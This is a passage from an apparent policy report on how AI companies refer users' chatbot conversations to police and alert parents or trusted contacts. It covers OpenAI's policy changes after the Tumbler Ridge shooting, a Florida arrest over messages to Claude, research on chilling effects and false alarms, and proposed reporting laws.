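| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | Not specified |

**OpenAI** was the only company that limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and the only one that said people decide whether to make them. It was also the only one to exclude self-harm from police referrals, and the only one to describe the whole procedure from flag to referral. But the privacy policy it updated in September 2026 still lets it share data with governments to protect its "rights or property", or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms.

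OpenAI doesn't explain which document takes precedence. In the first round, the evaluators treated the broad clauses as powers the company had kept, and all three found that it had not limited referrals to imminent risks. They then adopted a rule that specific safety notices override general policies and repeated the seven judgements it affected. This time, all three found that OpenAI had limited referrals to imminent risks. The rule is reasonable, and the researchers report both results, but OpenAI's lead over the other companies on these points depends on that rule.

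**Microsoft** was the only company that limited how much information it passes on, though "limited information" is imprecise. Its statement about emergencies comes from a company-wide page on government requests, and the documents don't show that it applies to conversations with its Copilot chatbot.

**Meta** tells users that it may contact the police "based on our assessment" after it detects harmful conduct, but it doesn't specify who makes that assessment. In its AI terms, it warns that review of conversations may be "automated or manual (human)". A person may therefore read users' chats, but this wording doesn't establish that a person decides whether to contact the police.

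**Anthropic** reserves the right to report users to law enforcement "at our sole discretion". Its policy on government requests has an exception for emergencies that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". The evaluators didn't count this exception because they read it as covering emergency requests from governments. If it also covers reports Anthropic makes unprompted, the company's position is closer to OpenAI's.

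**xAI and Google** give the least detail, and neither names the police as a recipient in the relevant clauses. xAI may disclose information to "others" to protect the safety of "any person", and Google may share it "outside of Google". On a separate page, Google lists bomb threats, school shootings and suicide prevention as examples of emergencies, but that page deals with requests from governments.

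None of the six companies requires an identifiable target for a referral or discloses which specific facts decide whether it makes one. OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" but doesn't publish them. The other five companies' documents don't rule out sending a suicidal person's conversation to the police.

None of the six companies promises to tell users that it has referred them. Five normally notify users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta will still do so if an emergency delays the notice. A user may therefore be told when the police ask for her conversations, but not when the company volunteers them.

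Companies have some reasons to keep their criteria vague. They can't list every danger in advance, and a strict rule might prevent them from reporting a real attack. They may also worry that publishing the criteria would help dangerous users avoid detection. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish the kinds of facts that matter, such as a target, a weapon or a date, but not how their software detects them. An attacker could probably guess most of those kinds of facts anyway.

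The study covers only what companies published at one time, and their internal practice may be stricter or looser. It leaves out Grok within the social network X, and the researchers found no law-enforcement policy for xAI. The three evaluators followed the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied them consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines were right. They agreed least about the information passed on, where all three gave the same answer for only three companies.

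### How OpenAI's policy has changed

OpenAI has used the words "imminent" and "credible" since before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but they now cover more cases. When its staff reviewed the shooter's account in June 2025, the standard was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

That August, OpenAI said in a post that it might refer a case if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to protect users' privacy. The following month it announced stricter rules for minors, and Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reported that the changes included contacting the police. A suicidal teenager may therefore still be referred to the police, despite the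 August statement.

On 26 February 2026, 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had revised its criteria for police referrals several months earlier, with advice from mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today.

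She also made four commitments:

- to keep strengthening the referral criteria, working with the Canadian government and experts;
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- to direct distressed users to help in their own area; and
- to get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts.

The last commitment responded to OpenAI's failure to find the shooter's second account before her name became public, even though the company already had a system for finding repeat offenders.

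OpenAI put the more flexible test into its public notice of 28 April 2026, which is still its main statement on referrals. The central phrase, "imminent and credible risk", has barely changed, so a user comparing the two versions would struggle to tell what OpenAI now reports. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for revealing so little about how the system works.

The April notice doesn't mention whether self-harm cases can go to the police. Cheon and colleagues treat the August 2025 statement as still in force because OpenAI has not withdrawn it. That is a fair reading, but the word "currently" in that statement leaves the company free to change its practice.

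In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seemed to be fixating on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. These measures could interrupt someone who is planning an attack, but they don't warn anyone else. They may also end a conversation before the user reveals a target.

### How many referrals

OpenAI reports making more than 200 proactive referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which is still the only public count of such referrals known from any AI company. It also reports receiving 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year, or about 14 a quarter. The figures cover different months, but if both periods were typical, OpenAI contacts the police about possible violence roughly 14 times as often as governments send it an emergency request.

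Police usually request information because they already suspect something. In a proactive referral, the suspicion comes from the AI company's own search of conversations that nobody has complained about. Official reports on government requests therefore leave out proactive referrals, which may be the more common way for a private chat to reach the police in an emergency.

OpenAI claims that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, the company supports this claim by linking to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. OpenAI sent the farmer's information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities later released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The case shows that a referral can lead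 to action in another country, but it doesn't show whether the farmer would have hurt anyone.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or a breakdown by country. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI also has not published how many accounts it bans or pauses.

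### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

Companies are more specific about alerts to parents than about referrals to police, perhaps because alerts are easier to explain. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, but they can't read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

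Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, Constantin reported. It is working on a similar alert for accounts that it pauses. A parent can learn this way that a child may be dangerous to someone else, and could lock away a gun or talk to the school. OpenAI still does not notify the person the child threatened.

These alerts depend on parents linking their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives the teen version to anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. The teen version changes how ChatGPT behaves but doesn't give OpenAI a parent to contact.

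In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a trusted-contact feature for adults who use ChatGPT. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, OpenAI notifies the contact. The warning gives the user a chance to call the contact first, but it could also make the user stop typing.

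Meta introduced parental alerts for its AI assistant in July 2026. A separate AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even if the reference is subtle. Meta says people will review the flagged chats before it sends an alert. If the teenager's intention is ambiguous, Meta will "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent, which will produce more false alarms than a stricter test. Most false alarms will lead to an awkward conversation, but some teenagers are distressed because of the parent who gets the alert.

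Cheon and colleagues argue that if OpenAI and Meta can describe which conversations lead to an alert and who reviews them, they can do the same for police referrals.

### The Florida arrest

In September 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs over messages she had written to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the case from a local account of the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County sheriff's office right then. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day.

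Anthropic's software reportedly flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers judged them serious enough to report to the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a "diary".

Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reported it on 5 October. Cheon and colleagues found no confirmation of an indictment or trial. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article, according to which this was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

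If the arrest report is accurate, the referral is easy to defend. The woman named a target, claimed to have a weapon and wrote that she would act immediately. A person reviewed her messages before Anthropic reported them. The reported purchase of a gun made it riskier to assume that she was venting, though that might explain why she hadn't attacked anyone in the 20 hours between the two messages.

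The case also shows how little a company's documents can reveal about its practice. Anthropic apparently had people review the messages, as the fourth condition requires, but the policies that Cheon and colleagues examined don't commit the company to human review. A user who read those policies would have learned that Anthropic could report her, but not how it would decide whether to do so.

### Is it a threat if only an AI receives it?

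A referral can be justified even if the user has committed no crime. The police might talk to her, help her get treatment or ask a court to order her guns removed. Whether she could be prosecuted for the messages is a separate question, because a threat normally reaches its target or someone who might pass it on.

Florida's law on written threats covers messages that a person sends or transmits in a way that lets others view them. A prosecutor could argue that the woman sent her words to a company whose staff can read flagged conversations, and that one of them did. Her lawyer could reply that she thought she was writing privately to software. If the chance that someone might one day see the words were enough to meet the viewing requirement, a paper diary could meet it too, although the law still wouldn't cover the diary because its writer doesn't transmit it.

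The First Amendment creates another difficulty for the prosecutor. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who believes nobody will read her messages may not be aware of that risk. That defence will become harder to believe as more people learn that AI companies review chats and report some of them.

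No court is known to have decided whether words written only to an AI can be a criminal threat. The Florida man whom OpenAI reported for planning to kill his former girlfriend pleaded guilty, so no jury had to weigh what he had told ChatGPT.

Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should review a referred conversation before prosecutors can use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. The judge could consider whether the referral met the first four conditions and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. The proposal is based on a federal law that bars prosecutors from using addiction treatment records against a patient without consent or a court order. The comparison is imperfect because that law protects people who seek treatment, while people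 use chatbots for almost everything.

Anyone reviewing the Florida case this way would probably find that Anthropic was right to call the police. They would then have to ask whether the woman had really bought a gun and, if so, whether she meant to use it. If there was no gun and no other preparation, the charge would rest entirely on what she had typed to Claude.

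## Do reporting duties stop people confiding, and how many alarms would be false?

The woman whom Florida deputies arrested over her messages to Claude reportedly told them she used it like a "diary". People who learn that a company may read their messages and call the police might stop confiding in an AI, including many who would never hurt anyone. This is known as a chilling effect. Because so few users plan violence, even an accurate referral system can report more harmless people than dangerous ones.

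Most of the evidence on whether reporting duties stop people confiding comes from doctors, therapists and domestic-violence services. Much of it records what people say they would do or remember doing, and very little measures what they did.

### Promises with exceptions

The best experiment on doctors' promises of confidentiality is Ford and colleagues' *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). It randomly assigned 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California to hear one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

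Among pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The share willing to seek care in future was 67% with a promise and 53% without. The exceptions made pupils less willing to return to the doctor, with 62% saying they would after the conditional promise and 72% after the complete one.

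An AI company that refers threats to the police can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, so it must choose between stating the exceptions and not mentioning them. The trial gives mild support for stating them, since 62% of pupils would return to a doctor who did so, compared with 53% for a doctor who said nothing. But each group had fewer than 200 pupils, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance. The pupils were also imagining a visit to a doctor on a tape, and none of them had to disclose anything.

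*Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed 1,295 high-school students in Massachusetts and found that 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. This is more relevant to OpenAI's and Meta's alerts to parents than to police referrals. The 25% figure also reflects only what students said they would do, and a teenager who would skip a doctor's appointment might still tell an AI assistant about the problem.

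### What patients hide

Studies of people who have already concealed something give more direct evidence of behaviour. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), 66 therapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought even mild suicidal thoughts could lead to. Shame mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. The study can't show how common concealment is, because the researchers chose people who had hidden their thoughts.

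*Patient perceptions shed light on unexpected suicide attempts* (Richards, 2019) describes a study of patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm during a visit and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Richards and her colleagues at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health-care provider, found these patients through medical records, and her collaborator Ursula Whiteside interviewed 26 of them. Some had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, overreaction and losing control of their lives. Others had not been having suicidal thoughts at the time of the visit, so a promise of confidentiality would not have changed their answer.

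Few researchers have studied whether reporting duties stop people confiding. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review, found only four studies, a tenth of those it covered, that gave reasons for not disclosing suicidal behaviour. The reasons included fear of hospital and loss of privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz also heard that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, although 988 centres seldom send help without consent. People seem to respond to a consequence that they may think is much more likely than it is.

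### Abuse survivors and mandatory reporting

*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest survey, which deals directly with a duty to report. It analyses answers from 2,462 adults who contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline's online chat in spring 2015 and filled in the survey while waiting for an advocate.

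Thirty-five percent had at some time not asked someone for help for fear that the person would have to report what they said. Of the 718 who explained further, 19% had turned to nobody. Many feared that the police would arrest their partner, who would then retaliate or stop supporting the family. Others feared losing their children, and a few feared homelessness or deportation.

Of the 341 survivors who had asked someone for help and been warned about that person's duty to report, 61% changed what they shared. About a third of those who changed their account withheld or misrepresented something, and 23% stopped seeking help, either from that person or altogether. A few (2.5%) instead told everything in order to trigger a report.

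Where someone did make a report, 51% of survivors thought it made their situation much worse and 1.8% thought it made it much better. The article gave the number of respondents as 2,322, but a correction reduced it to 168, so those percentages represent roughly 86 people and three people.

The survey also probably missed many survivors for whom a report had ended the abuse, as well as those who had given up on help, because everyone in it was still looking for help. About 40% of the people invited agreed to take part. Survivors are also less hostile to reporting than these results suggest. Lippy and colleagues cite work by Jordan and Pritchard in which only a small percentage opposed mandatory reporting outright, though nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them.

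The people survivors most often avoided telling were relatives and friends, who in most states have no duty to report. Fear of a reporting law can therefore stop people from confiding even in those the law doesn't cover. OpenAI's distinction between threats to others and self-harm might likewise fail to prevent this fear, because a suicidal user who has heard that "ChatGPT calls the police" may never learn of the distinction.

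### Did duty-to-warn laws raise the homicide rate?

The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised states' homicide rates by 5%, or 0.4 per 100,000 people. He suggests that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, while therapists avoid the subject or turn risky patients away. Some patients then commit killings that treatment might have prevented.

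An earlier version, in his dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), sets out the method. It uses data from 1981 to 2003 and a fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is:

log of homicide rate = a × mandatory law + b × discretionary law + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Each law counts as 1 in the years when a state has it and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. What remains is the rise or fall of homicide in a state, relative to the others, after it adopted the law. Edwards's value for *a* was about 0.05, or 5%. He found no significant effect for discretionary laws, which allow therapists to warn but don't require them to, although that estimate was too imprecise to show that such laws are harmless.

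The effect was around seven percentage points larger when he left out killings by strangers, whose victims a patient would seldom have named in therapy. The laws also had almost no detectable link with manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, as one would expect if the effect did not simply reflect a general rise in crime.

However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental-health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, homicides by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. He replies that the group should also include people whom the laws kept out of treatment. Even so, that is a large increase to attribute to a rule that many therapists misunderstand. When Pabian and colleagues surveyed psychologists, 76% chose the wrong description of their own state's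 law.

Timing is another problem because many states adopted these laws between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was contributing to murders in American cities. Edwards controls for cocaine arrests and drug deaths but concedes that good measures of crack use are scarce. Economists have since shown that models of this kind can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time. California, where the duty began, does not contribute directly to the basic estimate because it had the law before the data start.

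Edwards took his evidence that patients confided less from surveys of therapists, and he did not observe any patients either. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. He acknowledges that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

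The 5% estimate has no known independent replication. It is a reason to take the risk seriously, but a poor basis for predicting what a duty on AI companies would do. His explanation depends on people losing treatment that would have stopped them from killing, and nobody has shown that talking to a general chatbot has that effect.

### What chatbot users believe

Chatbots encourage people to confide. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), an interview study, participants said they shared more when the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with feeling. One had talked at length about a father's death to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Most had done nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes experiments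 by Lee and colleagues in which people revealed more about sensitive topics when the chatbot "revealed" things about itself. These experiments show that a chatbot's design affects how much people disclose, but not that people tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person.

Some of this openness rests on a mistaken belief that the law protects what people tell chatbots. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support at least once a month. They left out the word "privacy" when recruiting to avoid attracting people unusually worried about it. Participants wrongly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their chats as they would a conversation with a licensed therapist. They also tended to think emotional disclosures needed less protection than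 financial or location data.

Kwesi and colleagues held 21 interviews, too few to show how common the mistake is, in August and September 2024, a year before OpenAI described its police referrals. But if many users make the mistake, they have not yet weighed the risk of a referral, so their behaviour so far is weak evidence of what they would do after reading about an arrest.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran and colleagues (2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users short scenarios in which somebody shared chatbot data. Consent and anonymity made sharing more acceptable, whereas the recipient and the purpose made no significant difference. A police referral has neither consent nor anonymity, but the users were judging imagined cases, and people may feel differently when somebody's life is at stake.

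No published study appears to have measured what users did after the news of Tumbler Ridge or the Florida arrests. Growth in ChatGPT's audience doesn't show that people still confide in it as much, because total use can rise while people stop mentioning certain subjects. The closest evidence is a study by Jonathon Penney, cited by Cheon and colleagues, which found that Wikipedia readers viewed terrorism-related articles less often after the June 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. The effect on chatbots could be smaller, because confiding in something that seems to listen is harder to give up than looking up a subject, or larger, because a confession is more incriminating than a page view.

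### Ten planners in a million users

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how rare real plans are. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any company's system.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 users are planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags nine planners and about 1,000 harmless users, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. Employees then read the flagged conversations. If they pass on 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones to the police, the police hear about roughly 10 harmless people and eight of the 10 planners.

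Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless users | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of false flags | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
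| Only one user in a million plans violence | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| Half the planners stop confiding | 4.1 | 10 | 29% |

The last row shows how the two problems are related. If people with real plans hear about referrals and stop confiding, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, the system will miss them and a larger share of its alarms will be false. These people have the strongest reason to leave, though many may be too disturbed or too careless to do so.

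An error rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve. The suicide-risk model that Glasner and colleagues tested had a rate of about 0.6%, which would mean some 6,000 false flags per million users. A vendor's accuracy figure also means little unless the vendor specifies whether it applies to messages, conversations or people. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations and a user has 100 of them, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Across a million users that would be 95,000 people, though the true number would be lower because some users, such as crime novelists, would be flagged repeatedly.

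Human review may also work less well than the example assumes. Reviewers see the same words that the software misclassified, and the false alarms that reach them include the jokes, stories and outbursts that sound most serious. In Lawrence, Kansas, most of the school district's alerts were non-issues even after Gaggle's staff had screened them.

Suicidal talk is much easier to flag accurately because it is far more common. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users engage in it each week, or 1,500 in a million. The same detector would flag 1,350 of them and about 1,000 others, so more than half of its flags would be correct even before human review. However, correctly flagging suicidal talk is not the same as predicting suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a person labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts she never expressed, while someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress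 and may suffer harm in the mental-health system.

With 900 million weekly users, the starting case would produce about 16,000 referrals. OpenAI reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Real planners may be much rarer than 10 in a million, or OpenAI may be missing or choosing not to report most of them, and its published count doesn't show which.

### Weighing mistakes against silence

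A mistaken referral can lead to a short conversation on the doorstep or a night in a cell, like the one the 13-year-old in Tennessee spent after her joke. It can also lead to a psychiatric ward. Researchers at the New York Fed found that patients whose cases they considered "judgment calls" had significantly worse outcomes, in suicidality and later crime, if doctors hospitalised them against their will. deBoer disputes the method in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* and wants the paper retracted. The harm from a mistaken hospitalisation is therefore uncertain, but it would be unwise to assume there is none.

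A legal duty would probably increase the number of false alarms. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that it would give companies a strong incentive to err on the side of caution. In the table, that means reviewers who pass on 5% of false flags instead of 1%. New York made a similar choice in the SAFE Act, which requires clinicians to report patients "likely" to cause harm. MDedge reports that this put about 75,000 people in a state database. The governor credited the law with keeping guns from dangerous people, but the size of the database doesn't show how many of the people in it would have hurt anybody.

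Failing to report can also lead to deaths, as it may have done at Tumbler Ridge. CIGI points out that the police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats, and argues that companies judge threats from partial information. The same facts also support reporting, because officers who had some of the missing context could have combined it with the chats. A referral is most useful when the police already have the context the company lacks, but the company can't tell from the chat when they do.

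Suppose the police could prevent an attack in one of every four correct referrals. In the starting case, they would prevent two attacks and make 10 mistaken visits per million users, a tradeoff many people would accept. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users, they would make 100 mistaken visits to prevent the same two attacks. That is still defensible if officers come for a polite conversation, but much harder to defend if they arrive with guns drawn.

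Chilling effects could outweigh both numbers. If news of police referrals led one in 10 of the 1,500 suicidal users to stop mentioning their suicidal thoughts, 150 people would go quiet so that the police might hear about eight planners. How much those 150 would lose depends on what the chatbot was doing for them. A user it might have persuaded to call 988 would lose a good deal, but one whose delusions it was feeding might be better off. The one-in-10 figure is an assumption that no study of chatbot users supports or rules out.

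How a company makes the referral may also matter. Therapists, though not patients, have reported that warning someone did no harm to the relationship, or even helped it, when they talked to the patient first, while unannounced warnings damaged it. ChatGPT warns users before OpenAI notifies a trusted contact, but it would be unsafe to give the same notice to a user who has just named the person he plans to harm.

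### What data would settle it

The most useful missing data is whether police found a weapon, an identifiable target or other preparation after each referral, and whether they arrested the user, arranged care or simply left. Whether an attack followed is a poor test, because a successful intervention and a false alarm both end without one.

Missed cases are harder to count. In the starting example, the detector overlooks one planner among nearly a million unflagged users, so a random check of 100,000 would probably miss that person too. Investigators would do better to work backwards from known attacks, as schools could from known cases of self-harm.

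Companies already hold most of the data needed to test whether reporting makes users confide less. OpenAI could run a classifier over conversations from before and after a widely reported arrest to see whether users mention suicide or violence less often. It would have to use the same classifier for both periods, because a better one would find more cases even if users were saying less. Other events around the time of the arrest could also affect what users say, so an experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly show new users one of two truthful notices about referrals, either a brief one or one explaining that it treats self-harm differently from threats to others. It could then compare how many users in each group disclose suicidal thoughts and how many go on to accept help. This would repeat the design of Ford and colleagues, using real disclosures instead of a questionnaire.

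## What would a workable rule and procedure look like?

Legislators and employers are having to make rules before anyone knows how much police referrals discourage people from confiding in AI. Canada's Bill C-34 is before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The bill would require AI companies to disclose how often they notify the police, but would not itself require them to notify anyone.

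### A legal threshold for calling the police

British Columbia wants a duty to report as well as disclosure. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, its premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold above which AI companies must report users to the police. He asked for "a clear and transparent threshold that protects the companies" as well as the public, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). The threshold would protect companies because one that reported a user would be following the law and would not have to worry about breaching the user's privacy. When Bill C-34 appeared in June, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed it but regretted that it lacked such a threshold, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

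In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who have reporting duties when patients pose a serious threat. She argues that companies will keep choosing inaction as long as they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting law is worth considering but hard to write. If it covered every suspicion, police would get more reports than they could handle, many of them about harmless behaviour. If it were narrow, she said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), "the chances are it's not going to differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. Canada considered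 a reporting requirement in 2021 but dropped it after significant pushback.

Even a narrow law would hold every company to one test and let a regulator penalise those that ignored it. Currently, OpenAI can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, and Cheon and colleagues found that the other five companies they studied had not limited their referrals to imminent threats.

The difficult choice is whether to require imminence. Laidlaw would like the police to hear about real concerns even when no attack is imminent, a standard that might have covered Van Rootselaar's account. A proposed California law, the PAUSE Act, instead deals with "credible crisis expressions", which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. That test doesn't depend on timing, but it requires a sign of intent, which Van Rootselaar may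 not have given before her ban.

### Putting experts between the company and the police

Under Eby's proposal, the company would still decide whether a threat met the threshold. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's March 2026 article for a Minnesota law journal, proposes moving that decision outside the company. Companies would have to report to a tipline any content that their algorithms had flagged as a serious threat. The tipline could consult an organisation of experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. Van Dort models the proposal on section 2258A, the federal law on reporting child sexual abuse material.

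She acknowledges that a police visit to someone who has done nothing wrong can escalate and cause serious harm. She answers that expert screening would keep the police out of most such cases, though it could not remove the risk. She also concedes that her law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was unclear.

The trigger she proposes is a bigger problem. Section 2258A requires actual knowledge, but an algorithm's flag is only a guess until somebody reads the conversation. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users. A service with 900 million users would then send the tipline more than 900,000 people's conversations. If the company's staff reviewed the flags first, the total would be about 16,000.

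Section 2258A lets companies decide what to include in a report, as Amazon's unusable reports showed, though Van Dort describes it as requiring the whole communication and the account's location. A law on threats would have to specify what each report must contain, or the experts would have little to assess.

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, also wants an independent triage body, with Parliament setting the thresholds. In *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (2026), he dismisses OpenAI's promise to report more cases directly to the police as "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". He points out that employees did review Van Rootselaar's account, but argues that human review is only as accountable as the company that conducts it. He wants flags assessed by professionals who can distinguish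 violent ideas from intent and who are answerable under public law.

Robert Diab, the law professor who wrote the CIGI article on compulsory reporting, has doubts about this compromise. Canada already has a similar body for banking, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides what to pass to law enforcement. Diab accepts that such a body for AI could reduce over-reporting and clarify who is accountable. But it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and its staff would still read fragments without knowing the person's circumstances.

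Diab's first objection has lost some force, because OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations and report some users. A triage body would at least have someone outside the company review those reports. The second objection depends on what the body could find out. Staff with legal access to police records could have supplied the context that OpenAI's reviewers lacked, but a new agency would then have access to sensitive records about people who have only typed something alarming. The comparison with banks is imperfect, because a bank has usually checked its customer's identity, while an AI company may have only an email address.

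Diab would rather have governments, advised by police and mental-health professionals, negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider. This could start quickly, but a company could abandon the standards just as quickly.

### Making the companies publish their rules

Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks the main lesson of Tumbler Ridge is that a minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out how their safety policy worked. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. The public could then judge a company by its process and by whether the company had followed it. If the published standards proved too strict, governments could develop uniform ones.

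He opposes lowering the threshold for police reports. He argues that technology companies handle nearly everything people write, so a duty imposed on chatbots would presumably spread to text messages, emails and stored documents.

Publication alone would have left OpenAI free to make the same decision about Van Rootselaar, and would have given her victims' families only a clearer explanation. Geist calls transparency a starting point, and there is some evidence that scrutiny changes what companies do, since eight of them improved their child-abuse reports within months of Senator Grassley's letters. But the law already required those companies to report, and Grassley was asking them to do it properly.

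### A duty to make the product safe

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to create a statutory duty of care. ARI's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) calls for companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and operate chatbots. Companies would also have to test for risks to minors and publish the results, and injured families would have a clear way to sue. ARI distrusts voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

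Critics say such a duty would hold back innovation and burden small companies. Writing for ARI, Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that safety rules did not ruin the car and toy industries, and that a court would expect less of a start-up than of a large company because the standard is reasonableness. But under that standard, a small company can't be sure what counts as reasonable until a court decides. Published tests would help if the law or a regulator specified what to test.

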